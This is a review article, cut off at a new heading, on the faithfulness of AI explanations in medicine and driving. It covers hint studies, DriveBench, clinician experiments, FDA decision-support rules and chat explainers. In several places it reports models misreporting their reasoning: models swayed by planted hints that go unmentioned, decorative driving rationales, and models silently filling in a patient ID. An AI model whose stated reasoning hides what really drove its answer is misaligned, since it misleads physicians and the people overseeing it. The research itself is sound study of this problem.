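Another approach is to add something to the question that shouldn't affect the answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway language models without the models ever mentioning them in their written reasoning, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* did this with models trained to reason at length before answering, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

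Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, mostly from outside medicine. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, for example by saying that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to that answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 74.8% of its cases, nearly twice its earlier result. Young used more explicit hints and a looser standard for what counted as acknowledging them, so percentages from different studies are not comparable.

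Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

A product that hides the model's reasoning and shows physicians only a short justification would remove most of the evidence that something improper had swayed the model. A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

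Afolabi and colleagues added hints to their medical questions, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT-5's and Gemini's almost never did. A referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis might have a similar effect, though a model could reasonably treat a flat statement of the correct answer as an instruction.

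*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to give more weight to a patient's cough. An explanation that cites the cough would be incomplete, but the cough would still have affected the answer. Even so, a physician would want to know about the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary benchmark questions without planted hints.

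### Predicting the next answer

The most favourable results come from testing what a reader can learn from an explanation. Suppose a model predicts that a 45-year-old man has no heart disease and gives an explanation. A reader then guesses what the model will predict for a similar patient who is 65. If the explanation mentioned that the man's age counted in his favour, and age does affect the model's predictions, it should help the reader guess correctly.

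Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, three of them medical: heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer. The cases in most pairs differed in no more than two facts. Five other language models acted as readers and predicted the second answer, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

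gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If readers predict a model's behavior correctly 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37% and were highest on average for the diabetes data. So explanations contain information about how a model will behave, but they removed at most about a third of the readers' errors. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after seeing them.

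Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. Depending on the model family, the gain was 30% to 36% with the model's own explanation and 28% to 33% with the substitute. The model's own explanation was consistently better, so it carries some information specific to that model, but most of the gain came from a sensible justification that another model could have written.

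These findings are compatible with the poor results of the removal tests, because an explanation can list several reasons that made no difference and still include the one that helps a reader predict the next answer. The readers were language models, and physicians might do better or worse. All the medical tests so far rely on exam questions or short, structured cases. The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in clinical evaluation and found no clinical study that compared a model's stated reasoning with its internal computation.

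### Driving scenes the model cannot see

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a test with about 20,500 questions on road scenes, such as whether a car ahead is turning or what the vehicle should do next. They gave the test to 12 vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. They showed each model clear images, completely black images, and images with one of 15 faults, such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera.

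The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving. Guessing would score about 33%.

| | Clear image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o did as well with a black image as with a clear one. The questions stated which camera had recorded the object and where it was in the frame, so a model could guess from that. Another language model graded GPT-4o's written answers about what the vehicle should do, and gave them 73 out of 100 without images and 76 with them. The last two rows show that some models did depend on the images. People did much worse when the images were faulty, as expected if they were relying on them.

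When the question mentioned the fault, some models replied that they could not tell how the object was moving. An operator's display could therefore pass known camera faults to the model that writes the explanations. Newer models may use images better, and answering questions about a scene is a different task from driving through it.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested two models that write out their reasoning and plan a driving path. It replaced their reasoning with text that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The planned path stayed almost the same whenever the model had camera images or data on the car's recent movement. The models' written reasoning was "functionally decorative" because they produced it alongside the path and did not use it to choose the path.

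*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give justifications that did not match those paths. Training for consistency improved the match but reduced path accuracy by about 5%. An accurate justification must match the path, but a match is not enough, because "braking for the pedestrian" is consistent with braking even if the car braked for something else. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a more direct test, which edits the object cited in the reasoning out of the image and checks whether the path changes.

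### Would a simple rule be easier to understand?

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that users need something other than a better account of a model's internal reasoning. They need dependable links between an edit and its effect, so that they can change one fact and know what will follow. Their example is an invented clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. At first it uses a simple score:

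score = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1.0 (clear cause outside the heart)

Each true item adds to the score, and a patient with a total of 2 or more goes to the specialist. One patient is over 65 and has an abnormal ECG, but the troponin result is still pending. The score is 1.5, so the patient waits. When the troponin comes back elevated, a nurse changes that one entry and the score rises to 2.5. If the physician asks why, the nurse can answer, "ECG abnormal plus troponin elevated." This answer is short and complete because those two items alone reach the threshold.

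The clinic later adds a chat assistant, which recommends the specialist while troponin is still pending. The physician asks what it would recommend if only troponin changed from raised to normal. The assistant replies that the answer depends on the overall picture and that it would still lean towards the specialist. Its reasons are sensible, but the staff can't use them to predict what it will recommend after the next edit.

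The example shows why a dependable link is useful, but not that the score makes better decisions. The score treats a pending troponin result as normal, and many physicians would prefer the assistant's caution with an older patient whose ECG is abnormal. However, anyone can see this flaw in the score and correct it. Pafla and colleagues do not claim that simple models are always better, and they accept that a larger system could meet their standard if it gave users explicit information to edit.

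A chat assistant could also come closer to that standard by running the edit instead of predicting its effect. The interface would change troponin to normal, resubmit the case several times, and report how often the recommendation changed. Kamalov's system did something similar when it restored hidden test results to check claims about them. Asking the model to predict the effect is less reliable, though larger models are better at it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed edits meant to reverse their own predictions, and the share that worked rose 12 points with each doubling of model size.

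Rerunning the case shows what the model would do, which may differ from what it should do. A physician who learns that a normal troponin result would reverse the recommendation still has to decide whether that result should reverse it.

### When is a checkable argument enough?

A physician deciding about one patient may not need to know how the model reached its answer. Suppose the explanation is that a shadow at the base of the lung has a curved upper edge, which suggests fluid. The physician can check the scan for that edge. If it is there, it is evidence of fluid even if the model's answer came from the patient's notes.

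This defence of unfaithful explanations holds when the reader can see the evidence and has the skill and time to judge it. It applies to much of radiology and to some remote assistance, such as when an operator with a clear video feed reads that a plastic bag is lying in the lane.

It is weaker if the physician also counts the model's agreement as a second opinion. A physician who sees a faint shadow may become more confident because the model reported it too. But if the model predicted the shadow from the fever and cough in the notes, which the physician already knew about, the physician has counted those symptoms twice.

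A reader can also confirm every statement in an explanation and still miss what it leaves out. A physician who only checks whether the listed signs are present may not look for signs that point to another diagnosis.

Risk predictions are even harder to check. If a model estimates a patient's risk of kidney injury after surgery at 30% and cites age and blood pressure, the physician can verify both facts in the record. But the physician can't tell from the record or the patient whether those facts justify 30% or 10%, or whether they influenced the estimate at all. A hospital that wants to know whether the model relies on something irrelevant, such as which scanner took the image, also needs a faithful explanation, because its question is about the model rather than any one patient.

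Explanations of a vehicle's actions are often also claims about its software. If a message says that the car stopped for a plastic bag, the operator can see the bag in the video but cannot tell from it whether the bag is why the car stopped. The software may have detected a person partly hidden behind a parked van. If the operator permits the car to drive on because the message mentioned only a bag, the software could disregard the person as well.

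## Do written explanations help physicians judge AI predictions?

Even when a physician can check an explanation against the scan, only an experiment can show whether doing so helps catch wrong predictions. Kayser and colleagues ran the first large experiment comparing written explanations of X-ray findings with other kinds. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* then examined decisions about blood products. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested radiologists. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in 2026, tested primary care physicians and the general public.

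| Experiment | Participants | Task | Displays compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and medical students | Say whether a suggested finding is present on a chest X-ray | No explanation; saliency map; text; text and saliency map |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | 63 surgeons and physicians | Decide on blood products before surgery | Result only; result and SHAP; result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
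| Spitzer and colleagues | 101 radiologists | Diagnose a patient from a short history and a scan | No AI; short answer; list of five diagnoses; step-by-step reasoning |
| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians | Identify a skin condition from a photograph | Prediction only; saliency map; similar images; text |

### Agreeing more or judging better

In the blood-product experiment, clinicians made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They accepted the recommendation more readily when it came with both a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation than when it came with only the chart or alone. The experiment measured acceptance, so it does not show whether clinicians would have accepted bad advice just as readily. It also did not test the clinical explanation without the chart, so the effect of the explanation alone is unknown.

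Kayser and colleagues studied correct and incorrect AI advice separately. They recruited people who had trained in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, because such people know enough to disagree with an AI but still have reason to consult it. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays. The researchers told participants that each display came from a different AI, although the same image network made all the predictions. They also doubled the pay of the most accurate fifth of participants.

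When the AI was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a saliency map, a statistically significant difference before correcting for the number of comparisons. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% with the other displays. They spent about 43 seconds on an X-ray with text and 36 seconds on one without any explanation, so reading and checking the text took only about seven seconds.

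Whether an explanation helped also depended on its own accuracy. Three radiologists rated the facts in each explanation, and the researchers used these ratings to divide the explanations into a more accurate half and a less accurate half. Dividing each half by whether the AI's finding was right gives four cases.

| | More accurate explanation | Less accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | *Convincing:* the AI correctly reports pneumonia and describes it well | *Confusing:* the AI correctly reports aspiration (food or fluid breathed into the lungs) but describes it badly |
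| **AI wrong** | *Misleading:* the AI reports bleeding that is not there, with details that radiologists rated highly | *Revealing:* the AI wrongly reports atelectasis (a collapsed area of lung), and the poor description helps expose the mistake |

In convincing and revealing cases, the quality of the explanation is a good guide to whether the AI is right, so explanations should help participants judge its predictions. Participants were 6.3 points more accurate with text and a saliency map together than with no explanation, but 0.8 points less accurate with text alone.

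Text explanations did the most harm in misleading cases, where the AI was wrong but the text was fairly accurate. Participants were then about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had no explanation. The same tendency to agree helped them in confusing cases, where the AI was right but the explanation was poor. They were 6.6 points more accurate with a poor text than with a poor saliency map, because mistakes in the text were less likely to make them reject a correct finding.

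Participants therefore seem to have responded more to having a text than to its content. A likely reason is that bad text is harder to recognise than a bad saliency map. A map that highlights the patient's shoulder is obviously wrong, whereas this model's text sounded like a radiologist's report even when it was mistaken. A map beside the text may also help by showing when the AI was responding to a different part of the lung from the one the text describes.

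### Better explanations or better advice?

The radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues had an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. They diagnosed 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a collection of teaching cases. For each patient, they viewed a CT or MRI scan, read a description of about 55 words, and typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, which the researchers prompted in different ways.

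| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five diagnoses, each with a reason | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the group given step-by-step reasoning (a chain-of-thought explanation) clearly did better than the group without AI. It also scored 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group and 9.7 points higher than the list group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct GPT-4's mistakes.

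Another possible reason is that GPT-4 produced a new answer for each prompt, so the diagnosis could change along with the explanation. One patient had melanoma of the eye that had spread, and scans showed a mass in her eye and many more in her liver. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it diagnosed melanoma of the eye. Its short answer was metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma. Its list of five possible diagnoses did not include melanoma, so radiologists who received the list had to think of the right diagnosis themselves.

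The researchers made several adjustments to find out how much of the gain came from the explanations. The table shows the reasoning group's lead after each adjustment. A p-value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

| Adjustment | Lead over no AI | Lead over short answer | Lead over list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2 points (p = 0.001) | 7.2 points (p = 0.040) | 9.7 points (p = 0.004) |
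| Radiologists' experience and skills | 15.1 points (p < 0.001) | 7.0 points (p = 0.081) | 3.9 points (p = 0.325) |
| Time taken and length of the texts | 4.6 points (p = 0.012) | 2.5 points | 9.4 points |
| Whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct | Does not apply | Odds of a correct diagnosis 1.7 times as high (p = 0.016) | Odds 2.8 times as high (p < 0.001) |
| Only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong | 94.0% against 77.6% | 94.0% against 89.6% | 94.0% against 95.8% |

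The lead over working without AI remains after both adjustments that apply to it. The lead over a short answer is less certain. It remains after adjusting for GPT-4's correctness, but in the stricter comparison in the last row, the researchers found no significant effect of reasoning. That comparison is the fairest because every group received equally good advice. But it leaves out many cases where advice could make a difference, and the radiologists given a short answer were already right about 90% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

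The article also gives the 7.0-point figure in the second row as a comparison with the group without AI, so it may have mislabelled its results. If 7.0 and 3.9 are the leads of the short-answer and list groups over the group without AI, the reasoning group was still ahead of them by 8.1 and 11.2 points. The adjustment for length in the third row may remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate, because a fuller account of the evidence is bound to be longer. The reasoning averaged 189 words and the short answers 63.

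The radiologists' responses to wrong advice do not support the idea that reasoning helped them catch mistakes.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations from GPT-4. The figures for the list refer to its first diagnosis. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with full reasoning as with a short answer. The reasoning group did better than the short-answer group because it followed correct diagnoses slightly more often and received one more of them.

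These rates come from only four wrong diagnoses with reasoning, five with short answers and seven with lists, and the patients were not all the same. The figure for lists is still striking. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so a radiologist stops searching for a sixth. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists with step-by-step reasoning would have done better on average by copying its answer every time.

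### Does medical experience protect against persuasive text?

In the skin experiments by Xu and colleagues, an image classifier made the prediction, which was the same in every display. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, then wrote a justification. As in the X-ray experiment, the text had to support a label that was already fixed.

The lay participants judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how much each display changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

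| | Prediction only | Saliency map | Similar images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +9.5 | +10.9 | +13.4 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −15.3 | −17.0 | −21.1 |
| All photographs | +4.8 | +5.5 | +6.3 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong, but they had the worst effect when it was wrong. If the AI had been wrong half the time and the effects had stayed the same, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and showing the prediction alone would have lowered it by 3.0.

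The explanations seldom contained made-up details. In one case the classifier misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a recognised warning sign, and a lay reader could see some in the photograph but could not judge whether there was enough to matter.

The primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without the patient's history or an examination. Before they saw the AI's prediction, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 points on average. The bare prediction raised it by 25.8 points and text by 17.7, but the difference was not significant. The data are compatible with anything from text being 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better, so there is no good evidence that either helped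 these physicians more.

Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the physicians had very little accuracy to lose. If they were right about 11 of every 100 such photographs unaided, copying the AI's mistake every time could lower their accuracy by only 11 percentage points. The lay participants started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

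The score also misses most of the ways a physician could follow bad advice. Suppose a physician thinks a rash is eczema, but the AI wrongly suggests Lyme disease and the physician changes the diagnosis to match. If the patient has pityriasis rosea, a rash that usually clears up by itself, both diagnoses are wrong, so the physician's accuracy stays the same. But the patient may now get unnecessary antibiotics. Measuring this kind of reliance would require counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnoses.

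To test whether the difficulty of the task explained the result, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The share of "deferential" participants, whose only correct answers were on photographs that the AI got right, was also 6.7 percentage points higher among students. However, a participant who knows little dermatology could meet this definition without deferring to the AI, by failing to solve the two or three cases that the AI got wrong. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's predictions.

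*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics about the published study, is more cautious than the preprint. It describes an effect that "fades sharply, though not completely, with clinical training."

Text explanations did have one clear benefit for the physicians, which was that their confidence better matched their accuracy. The correlation between the two was only 0.08 without AI but 0.49 with text, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Physicians who can tell when they are likely to be wrong can better judge when to ask a dermatologist, although the experiment did not offer that option.

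### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's prediction. In the human-first groups, participants made a diagnosis, saw the prediction and could then change their answer. In the AI-first groups, they saw the prediction together with the photograph, made a diagnosis, and reconsidered it after the prediction disappeared.

The order made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the final answers. The gaps of half a point for lay people and two points for physicians could easily have arisen by chance. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was an average of 8.4 points higher with the AI-first order, but this difference was not significant either. Among physicians, the largest increase, 19 points, occurred with text.

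The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Their abstract also states that seeing the AI's diagnosis first led to worse outcomes when that diagnosis was wrong. The support for this is fairly weak, since it comes mainly from the number of deferential participants, which doesn't separate reliance on the AI from lack of knowledge. The AI-first groups also gave their final answers with the AI's prediction hidden, which would be unusual in a clinic.

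### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments' results differ largely because they compared text with different things. The 12.2-point gain in the radiology experiment is relative to having no AI, so it includes the value of GPT-4's diagnoses. The X-ray and skin experiments changed only the explanation, and text alone did not significantly raise the overall accuracy of people with medical training in either. The strictest comparison by Spitzer and colleagues, with equally good advice in every format, is consistent with these results.

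The findings on wrong advice are harder to reconcile. Text made the clinicians in the X-ray experiment more likely to accept wrong advice, but reasoning did not have this effect on the radiologists. One difference is that the radiologists were specialists, while Kayser and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were not. The results for lay people, medical students and physicians in the skin experiments also suggest that expertise matters, with the reservations already given.

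The tasks also differed. In the X-ray experiment, the AI named a finding and the clinician said whether it was present, so agreeing took one click. The radiologists had to type in a diagnosis, which gave them a reason to form their own view and made them unlikely to reach the AI's wrong answer by coincidence. Their agreement rates are therefore not comparable with those in the X-ray experiment.

Another difference is how easily the reader could check the evidence. GPT-4's reasoning about the woman with melanoma cited her years of blindness and the masses in her liver. Both were in the description the radiologist had just read, so the radiologist could confirm them immediately and concentrate on whether they supported the diagnosis. In the X-ray experiment, the text described faint shadows, and a clinician who was unsure about a shadow might see it differently after reading a confident description.

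The most important difference may be that all four of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format came with wrong reasoning, so the radiologists had a flaw to find. In the X-ray experiment, many wrong findings came with fairly accurate descriptions, and those findings did the most harm. A trial of step-by-step reasoning that included such cases might well produce a less favourable result.

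Spitzer and colleagues collected their data in late 2025 but used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and GPT-4V is from the same generation. Current models make fewer mistakes, so a text that encourages agreement will raise average accuracy more than it did in these experiments, even if physicians are no better at spotting the remaining mistakes. If a stronger model describes a scan accurately even when its conclusion is wrong, a larger share of its mistakes will be misleading ones.

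The explanations in the X-ray, radiology and skin experiments were also fixed, so participants could not ask about a point they doubted, as they could in a chat interface.

### The American rule on independent review

US law relies on physicians being able to check software's advice. Since 2016, it has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees the developer from review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that its developer intends it to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

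The current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from January 2026 and is not binding. To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, which data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies
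- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

This package is much more than a paragraph of reasoning, and none of the displays in the X-ray, radiology and skin experiments gave physicians anything like it, so those results can't show whether the full package works. The software in those experiments would count as a medical device anyway, because image analysis fails the first criterion. The experiment on blood-product advice is closer to what the exemption covers, but it measured only acceptance. None of the four experiments, therefore, directly tests the assumption behind the rule.

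These experiments give reason to doubt that showing physicians the basis of a recommendation is enough to stop them from relying on it. In the X-ray experiment, giving reasons made clinicians more likely to accept a wrong finding. In the radiology experiment, specialists who were shown the full reasoning still followed three in ten wrong diagnoses.

The guidance accounts for over-reliance. It excludes software for urgent decisions, on the grounds that a professional would not have time to review the advice. It supports its statements about automation bias with a single paper from 2004 on time-critical systems. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical. Lack of time is not the only obstacle, since the radiologists had no upper time limit.

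Under the third criterion, software must support a professional's judgement, not replace or direct it. The FDA gives a prioritised list of diagnostic options as an example of output that can qualify. However, radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list with reasons. One experiment with seven wrong first choices is too little evidence to overturn the guidance, but it suggests that offering alternatives does not by itself protect a physician's judgement.

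The guidance also states that seeing clearly how the software applied its logic to the patient will help professionals understand the recommendation. An unfaithful explanation does not show how the software reached its recommendation, so a physician who checks one is reviewing only an argument for that recommendation.

A developer could find out whether physicians catch mistakes by including wrong recommendations in a usability test and counting how many the physicians accept. FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases". The legal criterion concerns what the developer intends, so software can meet it without evidence from such a test.

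The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI, which includes the language models that write most of these explanations. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use the technology and asked for comments on how to assess them before and after they reach the market (FDA, 2026). It plans to draft guidance over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

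*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and other healthcare providers want the agency to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. They are talking about evaluating a product as a whole, but this also matters for the fourth criterion, which is about reviewing the product's advice on one patient. A physician who does not know how often a product is wrong has little basis for deciding how closely to check its recommendations.

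## How does a chat interface answer questions, and does it lead to better decisions?

Unlike a fixed explanation, a chat interface lets the physician ask questions. There are two kinds. In one, a separate model such as a risk calculator makes the prediction, and the chat answers questions about that model. If a physician asks "Why?", the chat can run a calculation on the model. In the other, a language model gives the diagnosis and then discusses it. It answers "Why?" by writing more text, which may not describe how it reached the diagnosis.

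### One question, three designs

A physician using a chat interface that explains a heart-disease model might ask, "Which findings drove the prediction for patient 42?" To answer, the software has to identify the patient and the calculation the physician wants, run the calculation, and put the result into words. Developers have divided this work between language models and ordinary programs in three ways.

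| Design | What turns the question into a calculation | What puts the result into words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained parser | A small language model trained to translate questions into a query language | Templates |
| Function calling | A general language model that picks from a list of functions | Templates |
| Function calling with a summary | A general language model that picks from a list of functions | The same language model, after reading the results |

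Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built an early system with a trained parser. Its query language has 24 operations, such as selecting patients, changing an input, ranking features and finding counterfactuals. The parser would translate the question about patient 42 into two operations, one that filters the data to that patient and one that calculates feature attributions. For a follow-up such as "And if his blood pressure were lower?", another operation retrieves the previous filter, so the physician doesn't have to name the patient again.

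To train the parser, a program fills the blanks in prewritten questions with the names and values in the hospital's data, which produces 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries. While the parser writes a query, the software blocks any word that would break the grammar, so every query can run. TalkToModel then tries several attribution methods and keeps the most faithful one. It tests each method by making small random changes to the inputs that the method ranks highest:

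score = average size of the change in the prediction

If the model relies on those inputs, changing them should change its prediction a lot. A template then turns the best-performing method's results into a reply.

The weak point is translating questions into queries. The best parser produced exactly the right query for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes, 66.4% about criminal reoffending and 63.5% about credit. For questions that needed a combination of operations absent from the training data, the figures fell to 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6%. Blocking ungrammatical queries doesn't prevent these errors, because a misread question still produces a valid query, which returns an accurate answer to a question the physician did not ask. If the parser left out the filter for patient 42, for example, the reply would rank the features for all patients. The templates restate which patients the answer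 covers, so an attentive reader could notice the mistake.

A general language model needs no such training. It receives a description of each available function and chooses which ones to run. It typically has difficulty when the function it needs is missing. If the physician asks whether a drug would lower patient 42's risk and no function can calculate that, the model should reply that it can't answer, but it may instead run the most similar function or call one that does not exist.

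The language model can also summarise the results in a sentence, such as "The prediction was mainly due to the patient's blood pressure", which is easier to understand than a table. But the summary can reverse the direction of an input's effect, as happened when some models put SHAP values into words, or include a figure that no function calculated. Slack and colleagues chose templates to avoid this risk.

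Even a perfect translator would struggle with the question about patient 42, because "drove" is ambiguous. It could mean the findings with the largest SHAP values or the findings that would have reversed the prediction if they had been different, and these may not be the same. Physicians often ask ambiguous questions. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, studied a chat for searching hospital records, which does not explain predictions but has to interpret questions in a similar way. It asked for clarification after 24.8% of the questions that health professionals worded freely, compared with 1.8% of the questions that the researchers had written for them. Nearly two thirds of these clarifications depended on knowledge of medicine or of the records, such as which patients belonged in a group. One further exchange was usually enough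 to resolve the ambiguity.

These figures include only the ambiguities that the software noticed. They also suggest that tests with carefully worded questions overstate how reliable chat interfaces would be in a hospital.

### A language model that never sees the results

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) describes the Explainability Assistant, a function-calling system that keeps all computed results away from the language model. The October 2026 version explains a decision tree, a model that predicts through a short series of questions about the patient. The tree predicts heart disease from 13 facts such as age, chest pain type and cholesterol, and it was right for 80% of 60 test patients.

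The language model receives the user's message, part of the earlier conversation, instructions and descriptions of twenty functions. Some functions explain a prediction by calculating SHAP values, searching for counterfactuals or rerunning the tree after the user changes an input. Others retrieve a patient's record, report the tree's accuracy, find patients whose predictions were wrong, describe the data or count the patients in a subgroup.

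The language model has to reply with two fields. The first, `function_calls`, lists the functions to run. For a question about patient 42's prediction and the features behind it, it contains `predict(patient_id=42)` and `feature_importance_patient(patient_id=42)`. The second, `freeform_response`, contains a sentence about what the model is going to do, such as retrieve the prediction and the SHAP values. The assistant's own server then runs the functions, and templates display the results next to the sentence. The language model never receives the results, even on later turns, when it gets the user's earlier requests and the function calls.

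Barbu and colleagues call this arrangement "Zero-Leakage". The server does not send patient records or SHAP values to the company running the language model, and the model can't misquote a result because it never receives one. However, anything the physician types still goes to the company, including a patient's name or symptoms. The model's sentence also appears on the screen exactly as written, so it could contain a false statement about the patient, although the user would see it separately from the calculated results.

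The rule prevents the model from doing much of what makes a chat useful, such as picking out the most important number, comparing two results or commenting on a surprising one. If the physician looks at the SHAP values and asks, "Why did the second one count against him?", the model can't identify which input was second. One participant in the user study complained that asking for the single most important factor tended to produce a ranked table. The model also can't use a strange result to detect that it has called the wrong function. A hospital could let a model read the results and still protect its data by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but the hospital would then need another safeguard against misstatements.

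Since the model can't correct itself, it has to choose the right function the first time. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 turns of conversation. They wrote some cases by hand, had Claude Opus 4.7 generate more like them, and then reviewed and corrected the generated cases. In 97 cases, the right response was to reply without calling a function, for example by asking for missing information or explaining that the assistant could not help.

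| Language model | Right response overall | Rightly called no function (97 cases) | Called a function that does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, mixture of experts | 89.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4, dense | 89.5% | 75.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.9% | 67.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.8% | 71.1% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.0% | 68.0% | 2.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0% | 69.1% | 1.5% |

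(A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each piece of text, whereas a dense model uses all of it.)

The models rarely called functions that don't exist, and such calls do little harm because the server can't run them. A valid call with the wrong details is more dangerous. When the user did not name a patient, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek sometimes filled in patient 0 or patient 1 without mentioning it, so a physician could read correct SHAP values for the wrong person. When a request conflicted with the earlier conversation, Gemini responded correctly in only 2 of 15 cases because it nearly always called a function anyway. Some models also answered questions about treatment or referral by running a series of explanation functions, although none of the twenty functions could answer them.

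The mixture-of-experts Gemma was the best at holding back from answering, but it handled only 71% of the follow-up questions that relied on earlier details, compared with 95% for Gemini and the dense Gemma. Several of the six models are small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models may do better. The researchers chose Gemini for their user study because its service was more stable, even though it was poor at recognising when to ask for clarification.

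### Chat or dashboard?

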